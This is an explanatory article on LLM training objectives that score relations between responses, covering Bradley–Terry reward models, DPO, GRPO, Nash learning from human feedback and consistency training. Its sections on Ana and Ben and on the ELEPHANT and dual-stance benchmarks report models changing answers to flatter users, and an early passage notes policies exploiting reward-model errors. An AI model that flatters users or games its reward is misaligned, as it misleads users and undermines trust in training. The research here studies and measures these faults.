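# Training objectives that score relations between model responses

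## What does it mean to score a relation between responses?

Large language models get much of their behaviour from training in which a grader scores their answers and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Usually the grader scores each answer on its own. A relational objective scores two or more answers together. The score can reflect which of two answers is better, how good several are as a set, whether answers to related prompts agree, or whether a model's description of itself matches its behaviour. Some faults, such as telling each user what that user wants to hear, can be impossible to see in any single answer.

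### The training vocabulary

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. For each prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible response y, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y given prompt x. Training changes the policy by changing the model's internal parameters.

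After pretraining, a model has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers correct this by collecting prompts paired with good answers and raising the probability of each answer, so that the model learns to imitate them.

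In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own response and needs no reference answer to imitate. A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to the prompt x and response y, and the algorithm shifts probability towards responses that score well. Most algorithms use the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt. Lambert notes that the reward usually applies to the response as a whole.

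In mathematics or programming a checker can often supply the number. For advice or tone there is no checker, so trainers gather preference data: one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person or another model preferred. From these choices they train a reward model, which can then give a number to any new response. But a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its errors. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account from the AI company Anthropic, already used this recipe of a learned score minus a KL penalty. In symbols, training maximises

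E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the policy at the start of this stage and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

### From one response to several

Without the penalty, what remains is the pointwise objective:

E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x)

E is the expected value, here the average over prompts x from the training data and the responses y that the policy samples for them. Each response has its own score, which doesn't depend on what the model does on other prompts. Supervised fine-tuning is pointwise too, since it adds up a separate term for each prompt and its answer.

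Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, propose a more general form:

E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)], with each yᵢ drawn from π(· | xᵢ)

The prompts x₁ to xₙ are related to one another. They can be paraphrases, the same request from different users, or even one prompt repeated n times. A single policy draws all the responses, with yᵢ as its response to xᵢ. The consistency function φ (phi) takes the whole group of prompts and responses and returns one number, which is higher when the desired relation holds. In the simplest version, φ is 0 when the relation holds and −1 when it fails. When n = 1, the formula reduces to the pointwise one.

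An objective is relational when the value of one response depends on what the others are. Having several responses inside the brackets is not enough. If φ is r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂), the average splits into two separate averages, so the objective is pointwise. A common way of training on mathematics is also pointwise. The algorithm samples, say, eight answers to a problem and compares each answer's score with the group average. The other seven answers help to estimate the advantage, but training still tries to raise the expected reward of a single answer.

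### One question, two users

Suppose competent economists disagree about whether a modest rise in the minimum wage would eliminate many jobs. Ana and Ben each ask a model this question. Ana mentions that she is campaigning for the rise, and Ben mentions that he is campaigning against it. The model tells Ana that few jobs would be lost and tells Ben that many would, and it gives respectable evidence each time.

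A judge who reads only the reply to Ana finds a defensible, well-supported answer and passes it. The reply to Ben passes for the same reason. A judge who reads both replies sees that the prompts differ only in the user's politics and that the model changed its answer to match. This is sycophancy, shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want.

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that the model answers "few" to Ana, and q the probability that it answers "few" to Ben. A pointwise reward that gives 1 to any defensible answer averages 1 whatever p and q are, so training has nothing to push against. Now let φ be 0 when the two answers match and −1 when they differ. Its expected value is

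−[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

The sycophantic model has p = 1 and q = 0, so it gets −1, the worst possible score. A model that always says "few" to both gets 0, as does one that always says "many".

A pointwise reward cannot favour matching answers without also favouring a particular answer. For "few" to both users to score higher than "few" to Ana and "many" to Ben, the reward must rank "few" above "many" in Ben's case. But for "many" to both to score higher than "many" to Ana and "few" to Ben, it must rank "many" above "few" in Ben's case, which contradicts the first ranking. A pointwise reward can still remove the sycophancy by declaring one answer correct and rewarding it every time. This is fine when a correct answer exists, but harder to justify when none does.

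This φ penalizes randomness as well as sycophancy. A model that tosses a fair coin for every user has p = q = ½, so the user's politics don't influence it, but its expected score is −½ because two tosses disagree half the time. The score for one pair of responses therefore can't distinguish sycophancy from randomness, and telling them apart requires repeated samples. The choice of φ also depends on a judgement about which differences between users should affect the answer. If Ana and Ben had asked whether to pay off a mortgage or buy shares, their different feelings about debt would have been a fair reason to give them different advice.

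Real models behave much like the one in the example. For *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each quarrel from the other party's side, which gave 1,591 pairs. The model under test had to label the narrator of each version either at fault or not at fault. Across 11 models, both parties were labeled not at fault in 48% of pairs.

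Unlike the minimum-wage question, these quarrels already had a verdict from the forum, so a judge given that verdict could identify the bad answer without seeing the other one. Cheng and colleagues used pairs for another reason. When a model clears someone whom the forum would blame, it may be flattering the user or applying a different moral standard, and one answer is not enough to tell which. A model that applies an unusual standard consistently should still favor the same side in both answers. However, the forced choice can misclassify a model that finds nobody at fault, because it would have to give the "not at fault" label twice and would count as sycophantic.

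Klem and Peters (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026) repeated the paired test on newer models in spring 2026, using 1,000 of these pairs. They tested each model through both the developer API and the consumer chat interface. The figures are the share of pairs in which the model cleared both sides.

| Model | API, default settings | Consumer interface |
|---|---|---|
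| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Randomness explains little of this. Klem and Peters sent every prompt through the consumer interfaces three times, and 91% of pairs got the same classification each time. Independent random classification would produce about 44%. The gap between the two columns is harder to interpret because Klem and Peters could not determine which feature of the chat products caused it.

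A test that presents only one side of an opinion can also find sycophancy that isn't there. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, "I think" followed by an opinion, asked whether it agreed, and separately did the same with the opposite opinion. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it rejected the reverse claim about as often, which shows a stable preference for books rather than sycophancy. On seven of the 25 topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took, at an average rate of 93%. Results from a model this small are a poor guide to current systems, but the same test can be used on models of any size.

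### The case against one input at a time

Pres and colleagues argue from cases like these that a family of stubborn failures comes from one modelling assumption, that developers can specify and evaluate behaviour on each input without regard to what the model does on related inputs. Their leading example is sycophancy. They also include confident wrong answers and incomplete logical generalisation, as when a model learns that A is B but fails to learn that B is A. Developers tend to treat these as separate defects with separate remedies. Pres and colleagues instead treat them as violations of different consistency functions, which developers can address with the same optimisation tools.

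The proposal is to train on a pointwise term and a relational term together, because a model that told both Ana and Ben "it depends" would satisfy φ perfectly without helping either of them. Training could, for instance, maximise the ordinary objective plus λ times the expected φ, where λ sets the weight of consistency.

Pres and colleagues also concede that pointwise training at scale may produce consistency across inputs, provided that the process behind the data is regular enough, the model is expressive enough and the data are broad enough. This weakens their thesis somewhat. One reason to expect such consistency where questions have right answers is that a model that answers everything correctly cannot contradict itself. They reply that developers have nearly used up the easily obtained text, and that sycophancy and factual inconsistency still persist.

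That reply is weaker than the example it is meant to support, because developers can generate new training problems and reinforcement learning does not need more web text. Sycophancy may also have persisted because the pointwise rewards were bad. Cheng and colleagues found that the human preference datasets they examined reward socially sycophantic responses. Training that rewards flattery will produce it, whether the objective is pointwise or relational. *Position* presents an argument with worked formalisations but reports no training experiment, so it cannot show how much of the problem better pointwise rewards would fix.

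The thesis is strongest for questions without a single right answer. For these questions, the obstacle in Ana and Ben's case is logical, so more data does not remove it. A model might still become consistent on them as a by-product of other training, but a pointwise objective that accepts either answer would not select for that consistency.

### What the relation compares

Pres and colleagues divide consistency functions into two kinds, according to whether one response describes the others. Relational scores can also be sorted into four classes by what they compare, and the prompt stays the same in two of them.

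When two responses answer the same prompt, the relation between them is "better than", and preference data record it directly. A preference model takes both responses and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. Common Bradley–Terry reward models learn from the same pairs but then score each response separately, so using comparison data does not guarantee that the training objective is relational.

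A set objective gives one score to several responses to the same prompt. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes the general scheme, set reinforcement learning, in which every response in the set receives the same learning signal. One such score, from *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), combines the success of the responses with their diversity, so a correct solution adds more to the score when the other solutions differ from it than when they are copies of it.

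**Answers to related prompts.** The Ana and Ben example belongs here, as does requiring a model to answer a paraphrase the same way it answered the original. Training for this kind of agreement is called consistency training. The required relation can be something other than sameness. For example, Pres and colleagues imagine teaching a model, as a new fact, that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. If the model affirms that, it should deny that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period.

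An objective can score the relation between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. For example, a model's statement that it gets about 70% of mathematics questions right can be scored only by comparing it with the model's answers to mathematics questions. If the two don't match, training can correct the description or change the behaviour to fit it. Some comparisons also need outside information, such as an answer key to check the 70% figure. Checking "I would refuse this request but not that one" only requires sending the model both requests.

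## Do reward models trained on comparisons already score relations?

Reward models trained on comparisons mostly don't score relations, because training uses the comparisons only to fit a separate score for each response. Two popular methods, direct preference optimization and group relative policy optimization, also largely score each response separately, though their names suggest otherwise.

### Turning choices into scores

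Trainers collect comparisons because absolute judgements are hard to make. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that the quality of a summary depends on its coherence, faithfulness and conciseness, and that it is simpler to ask people which of two summaries they prefer. Trainers then usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams.

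The model supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y_w won a comparison and y_l lost it, the model gave that result a probability of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Multiplying these probabilities over the whole dataset, taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

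loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 75 choose A. If d is A's score minus B's, the average loss is −[0.75 log σ(d) + 0.25 log(1 − σ(d))]. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.75, which means odds of three to one and a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. A gap of 2.2 would mean odds of nine to one.

Only the gap between two scores affects the predicted preference, so scores of 1.1 and 0 fit these 100 choices exactly as well as 101.1 and 100. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that adding any amount f(x) to every score for a prompt x changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training should end with. The policy is unaffected because its expected reward on that prompt rises by f(x) whatever it answers. So if each comparison was between two responses to the same prompt,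 scores of 5 for a poem and 3 for an answer to a tax question don't show that the poem is better.

After training, the reward model scores each response on its own, so reinforcement learning against its scores is pointwise, apart from the KL penalty.

The formula assumes from the start that each response has a separate score. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) explain that it assumes every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. The logistic shape is mostly a convenience, and a bell curve would give a similar model. The fixed value is a stronger assumption, since people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A have no such values.

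Preference datasets also contain far too few comparisons per response to estimate each response's score in isolation. A response usually appears in a single comparison, whereas Sun and colleagues note that the 130 models in one public chatbot ranking took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. The reward model therefore has to rely on features of the text that recur across many pairs, which also lets it generalise to new responses that nobody has compared with anything.

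### How little of the comparison the score needs

Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a usable reward model does not need Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry predicts how often people would choose each response, but picking the best of several candidates requires only the right order. They call this requirement order consistency, meaning that the learned score must rank any two responses in the same order as the true score. By that standard, scoring three responses 1, 2 and 3 is as good as scoring them 1, 10 and 1,000.

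This allows a much cruder method. The trainer labels the winner of each comparison 1 and the loser 0, discards the pairings, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one prompt and one response. The classifier's log-odds are then used as the reward.

To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model (a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier network and a classifier built from decision trees). They tested each kind with every combination of six language models of two to eight billion parameters, two Anthropic preference datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of labelling noise, four amounts of data and five random seeds, for 12,960 runs in total. An existing "golden" reward model labelled the data in place of human annotators, with noise that made between 5% and 38% of its choices wrong. Each trained reward model then chose the best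 of 500 responses, and the golden model scored that choice.

The Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better above that. Trainers can therefore discard the pairing and still get a usable score, which is strong evidence that the score does not contain the relation.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the result. The golden model gives every response its own score, so a true order existed by construction, and the runs say little about human preferences that have no such order. Picking the best of 500 also uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses their size. The best policy under that penalty is

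π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, a gap of 1.1 between A and B triples the odds of A over B relative to the starting policy. Doubling every score keeps the order but multiplies the odds by nine. Order consistency is therefore enough for choosing among finished responses, but not for determining what this kind of training produces.

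Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, and the reward models improved. Their explanation is that two responses to one prompt are often about equally good, so comparing them provides little information. The gain from mixing prompts was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Comparisons across prompts can also determine the arbitrary amount f(x), but that cannot explain the improvement here, because the 500 candidates all answered the same prompt.

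### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores anything that is the same for both. It cancels, which leaves a loss that involves only the policy:

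loss = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))], where r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step is larger when the current policy has the two in the wrong order.

DPO's implied reward r̂ depends on only one response, although both responses appear in the loss. With β = 0.1, a response that has become twice as likely as it was at the start of training has an implied reward of about 0.07, whatever response it was paired with in the dataset. The other response affects how training adjusts the score, as it does for an ordinary reward model. If Bradley–Terry describes the choices correctly and there are enough of them, DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same best policy.

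β also sets how far the policy has to move. At β = 0.1, an implied gap of 1.1 requires the odds of A over B to grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

DPO's data record which response won but not by how much. Amini and colleagues add that information by subtracting an offset from the gap inside σ. The offset grows with the difference in quality, so the policy must separate a good answer from a toxic one by more than from a slightly clumsy one. They compute the offset from quality scores for the individual responses, so the comparison becomes more informative but the objective is no more relational. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO and several related methods all fit differences between implied rewards to differences between target rewards. All of these methods therefore use comparisons to fit a separate score for each response.

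### Group relative policy optimization

Here the comparison happens during reinforcement learning. The algorithm that most developers used before, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and uses the prediction as the baseline for computing advantages. That network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to avoid this cost. For each question the algorithm samples a group of G answers, 64 in the original experiments, and a reward model scores each answer separately. The advantage of answer i is

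Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take four answers to a mathematics problem, two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. (Some software divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

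An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, but only through their rewards. If the rewards had been 1, 0, 0, 0, the one right answer would have had an advantage of 1.73. The two right answers in the first group each get +1, whether they are word-for-word copies or one is a proof by algebra and the other a proof by geometry. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) observe in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that, with rewards of 0 and 1, all the right answers in a group have the same advantage, and all the wrong answers share a different one.

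Subtracting the mean leaves the objective unchanged because probabilities add up to one. The policy cannot make every response more likely at once, so giving all of them the same extra advantage has no effect on average. A baseline computed from the other answers works like this. It reduces the noise in the training signal and leaves its average direction alone. GRPO's mean also includes the answer's own reward, but that changes only the scale, since

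rᵢ − (mean of all G) = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − mean of the others)

For a right answer in the first group, this is ½ = ¾ × ⅔.

*DeepSeekMath* presents the group-relative advantage as a good match for the comparative nature of reward models. This is right in an exact sense, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes the arbitrary amount f(x) that comparisons on a single prompt leave undetermined.

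### A test for relational objectives

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* supplies a test for telling relational objectives from those that merely contain several responses. Let f be a score for n responses to the same prompt. The problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning if some function g of a single response satisfies

E[f(x, y₁, …, yₙ)] = E[g(x, y)]

for every policy, with g itself independent of the policy. An average of separate rewards reduces, with g equal to the reward.

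The function g must be independent of the policy, because otherwise every objective would reduce to scoring single responses. As *Poly-EPO* explains, one can always define g(x, y) as the average of f over the other responses, holding y fixed. Those other responses come from the policy, so this g changes whenever the policy does.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the policy gives A with probability p. Draw two answers and let f be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The expected score is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at ½ when p is ½. A fixed g would give p·g(A) + (1 − p)·g(B), which is linear in p and so cannot match that curve. The objective is therefore relational. The expected score for an A is 1 − p, the chance that the other answer is B, so A loses value as it becomes more common.

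### What dividing by the spread does

If GRPO only subtracted the mean, it would reduce with g equal to the reward. But it also divides by the standard deviation, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that this makes the training signal a biased estimate of the direction that increases expected reward. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what GRPO increases instead.

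Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so with large groups GRPO divides the gradient of p by that amount. The result is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), because the derivative of that function with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore approximately maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts. This derivation leaves out the KL penalty and clipping, which is PPO's limit on the size of an update. Clipping has no effect when each batch of answers is used for only one update, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

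Davis and Recht treat other algorithms in the same way. Plain reinforcement learning maximises the average of the success rate p, and rejection sampling, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, comes close to maximising the average of log p. The slope of each function shows how much a small rise in p adds to the objective on prompts of different difficulty.

| Success rate on the prompt | Plain reinforcement learning | GRPO, large groups | Rejection sampling |
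|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Since 2 arcsin(√p) is not linear in p, no fixed g reproduces it, so by this test GRPO does not reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning. Yet it doesn't reward any relation between answers. Its value depends only on the success rate for each prompt, so a policy that always repeats one proof scores the same as a policy that produces ten different proofs, if they are right equally often. The division changes how much each prompt counts. Pass@k also reweights prompts. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that its gradient on each prompt is the ordinary gradient times a non-negative weight, though this weight comes from a score for the whole set of answers. The KL penalty fails the test too, because it contains the policy's own probabilities. Failing the test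 rules out a fixed score per response, but doesn't show that the objective depends on how the answers differ from one another.

Whether the reweighting helps is unsettled. Lambert describes a trade-off in which the division favours questions where nearly all the answers get the same mark, but dropping it gives less weight to hard questions with only a few right answers, which may be the most instructive. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the curves to plain p. With a single question, all the curves have the same solution, and a model flexible enough to get every question right would reach the same solution under any of them. The choice can matter when improving on one question makes the model worse at another.

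The effect is also weaker in small groups. For groups of eight, Davis and Recht's exact formula gives a weight of about 2.6 for a prompt with a 1% success rate and 1.9 for one with a 50% success rate. The harder prompt therefore counts about 1.4 times as much, compared with five times as much in the large-group table.

GRPO is closest to being relational when it uses groups of two and rewards can take values between 0 and 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantage is then +1 for the answer with the higher reward and −1 for the other, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.9. The reward model still scores each answer alone, but the answer's advantage depends on whether it beats another sample from the policy. Suppose a model can answer in a cautious style that always earns 0.6, or in a bold style that earns 1.0 on 40% of attempts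 and 0.5 on the rest. The bold style has the higher average, 0.7, but loses to the cautious style 60% of the time. Training on average reward therefore favours the bold style, while GRPO with groups of two favours the cautious one. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, this difference disappears, and GRPO with groups of two optimises the plain success rate.

The table shows where responses are compared in each method, with two relational methods at the bottom for contrast.

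| Method | Where the relation enters | What training increases |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model, then reinforcement learning | Data | Average of separate scores, less a KL penalty |
| DPO | Data | The same, if Bradley–Terry describes the choices |
| Reinforcement learning with the group mean subtracted | Baseline | Average of separate scores |
| GRPO, large groups, rewards of 0 and 1 | Baseline and scaling | A curved function of each prompt's success rate |
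| GRPO, groups of two, graded rewards | Baseline and scaling, which become a comparison | Chance of earning more than another sample |
| Preference model used directly as the reward | Data, judge and objective | Chance of winning a comparison |
| Set objective that rewards success and diversity | Judge and objective | Score of the whole set |

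## What changes when pairs of responses are scored directly?

If a judge compares two responses and training uses the verdict as the reward, a response's reward depends on which response it is compared with. Training then becomes a game between policies, and the solution can be a mixture of responses with no single best one. In experiments with AI judges, pairwise rewards have sometimes trained better models than separate scores, but they require much more compute, and style influences the judges more easily.

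### The game between two policies

A preference model estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, without scoring each response separately. Developers can build one by prompting a language model to pick the better of two answers, then training it further on human choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed training the policy directly on these probabilities.

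Maximising the average of P over pairs of the policy's own responses would achieve nothing. Each response is as likely to be y as y′, so the average is exactly ½ for every policy. Munos and colleagues instead set two policies against each other and look for

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the average preference for π's responses over those of π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The game is symmetric, so both players can use the same policy π*, which wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

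With the usual KL penalty on both policies, the payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

The last term has a plus sign because the opponent's penalty is the first player's gain. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β) / Z(x)

This is the formula for the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that a win rate against π* itself replaces the fixed reward r(x, y). The value of each response therefore changes when the policy changes.

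### A cycle of preferences

Suppose three equal groups of people rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, even though each person's ranking is coherent.

Each of the three responses wins one comparison by 2 to 1 and loses the other by the same margin. If pairs are sampled evenly, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and so predicts an even split in every comparison, although each actual split is 2 to 1. When the scores are tied, the best policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the starting policy, even if it nearly always answers A.

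In the game, a policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C, and a policy that always answers B or always answers C also loses to some other policy. No policy beats an even mix of the three responses. Against A, the mix ties when it draws A, wins a third of the time when it draws B and wins two thirds of the time when it draws C, which averages ½, counting a tie as half a win. It also averages ½ against B and against C.

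If the groups are instead 34%, 33% and 33% of the population, in the same order, A's average win rate rises to 50.5%, just ahead of the others, so maximising reward without a KL penalty produces A every time. The equilibrium changes only slightly, to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. Munos and colleagues argue from a similar population that the mixture represents disagreement better and is less sensitive to small changes in who gives the feedback. Their example shows that individuals with coherent preferences can collectively produce a cycle, but not how often real preference data contain one.

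A mixture can also give two users different answers to the same question, which the consistency score in the Ana and Ben example would penalise.

### When the majority and the average disagree

The two approaches can also disagree without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often the response in each row wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
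|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each rival 60 to 40, so voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner, and the game without a KL penalty always selects it. But B has the higher average win rate, and a Bradley–Terry fit on evenly sampled pairs puts B first. The fitted scores predict that B would beat A 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects both methods to known voting rules. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward amounts to the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, and Nash learning amounts to maximal lotteries.

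One argument for A is that a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. B's lead also depends entirely on including C, a response that nobody prefers to B. Without C, A wins. If the dataset has fewer than a third as many B–C comparisons as comparisons of each other pair, A also comes first, even though people's preferences are the same. Munos and colleagues show more generally that a Bradley–Terry reward model depends on the policy that generated the pairs. An ideal preference model does not depend on that policy, though one trained on limited data still may.

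The argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. If a first choice is worth 1 to a person, a second choice ½ and a last choice 0, B is worth 0.7 on average and A only 0.6. But if the majority values its second choice at less than ⅓, A has the higher average. Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, so they can't be used to determine which average is higher.

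Bradley–Terry also does not reliably find compromises. In an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), half the population ranks the options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pooled comparison is evenly split, so the data do not identify B as the compromise. The paper's method records which party made each comparison, learns a separate reward for each party, and combines the rewards using an explicitly chosen rule. If that rule favours balanced outcomes, the policy selects B.

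Another possible answer to the 60/40 problem is to give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, both standard methods always give the same response, even when the split is 50.1 to 49.9. They want each group's favourite to appear in proportion to the group's size, but pairwise data are not always enough to determine the sizes. If half the population ranks the options B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B, every comparison is an even split. The same is true in Zhong and colleagues' example, where the first choices are A and C rather than B and C.

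Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are compatible with the comparisons, and build a policy from that range. They prove that every group's favourite gets at least some fraction of its proportional share, and that a group's size limits how much it can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the 60/40 example, only one set of group sizes is possible. A can be the favourite of at most 60% of people, since only 60% prefer it to B. B can be the favourite of at most 40%, and C of nobody, so the shares must be exactly 60%, 40% and 0%.

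The choice between these answers is a judgement about fairness and depends on the prompt. For a question of taste, the model could avoid the choice by asking which kind of answer the user wants. On a disputed factual question, tailoring the answer to the user's group would be sycophancy.

### Reaching the equilibrium

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward. In the three-group cycle, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so training that always moved to the best reply would circle forever. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies Nash learning to image generators and stabilises training with two anchors. One keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which prevents large swings, and the other is the usual KL penalty.

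Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that uses a blend of the current policy and the starting policy as the opponent. At each step, the current policy generates one response and the blend generates another. The preference model compares them, and the update makes the first response more likely if its win probability, after the KL penalty, exceeds ½. Munos and colleagues prove that, for policies stored as a table of probabilities, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The final policy itself converges, so storing and averaging the earlier ones is unnecessary.

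Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Training against a blend of the current policy and a small share of the starting policy beat a conventional reward-model baseline in about 60% of comparisons. Self-play, in which the policy competes only with its current self, won about 49%, and training against the fixed starting policy won 15%. The researchers say these results do not establish that Nash learning is superior, because the methods used different learned judges during training and were not thoroughly tuned.

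The proof for tables doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove that, for policies defined by adjustable parameters, simple self-play converges if the KL penalty is strong enough but may become unstable otherwise. Their proximal point method removes this condition. It adds a temporary penalty for moving away from a recent policy, approximately solves that easier game, and then measures the penalty from the resulting policy. The proof still assumes that the training problem is well behaved, which they verify for simple policies but not for large language models in general. In experiments on artificial games and language models, a practical version performed competitively with existing methods.

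Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that an equilibrium may be too pessimistic a goal because it guards against the worst possible opponent. They replace the game with a random walk from one response to another. A response is more likely to be drawn next the more strongly people prefer it to the current one and the more likely it is under the starting policy. The walk is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current response. They prove that the distribution of responses approaches a stable mixture, with the remaining error shrinking by at least a constant factor per step. The guaranteed shrinkage is faster when giving each response its own score nearly explains the preferences.

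They also prove that in this nearly scalar case the chain and the game have almost the same solution. The first step of each approximately reproduces reward-based training, where a response's reward is its average preference over the starting policy's responses. The second step makes the main correction for cycles and other non-scalar preferences.

This helps explain the KL penalty's effect in the 60/40 example. Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C equally often. A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to that even mix, and B does best against it. In the regularised equilibrium, B is therefore the likelier answer when β is above about 0.43, and A is likelier below that. Trainers usually think of the penalty as a safeguard, but its strength partly determines whether the model gives the majority's favourite or the compromise more often.

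### Pairwise and pointwise AI judges

In most recent experiments, the judge is a language model that either scores one response (pointwise) or chooses between two (pairwise). Seeing both responses should make small differences easier to spot. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) compared a pairwise and a pointwise judge, both built on the same image model, on images of vehicles in generated driving scenes. The pairwise judge predicted the preferred image 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the pointwise judge.

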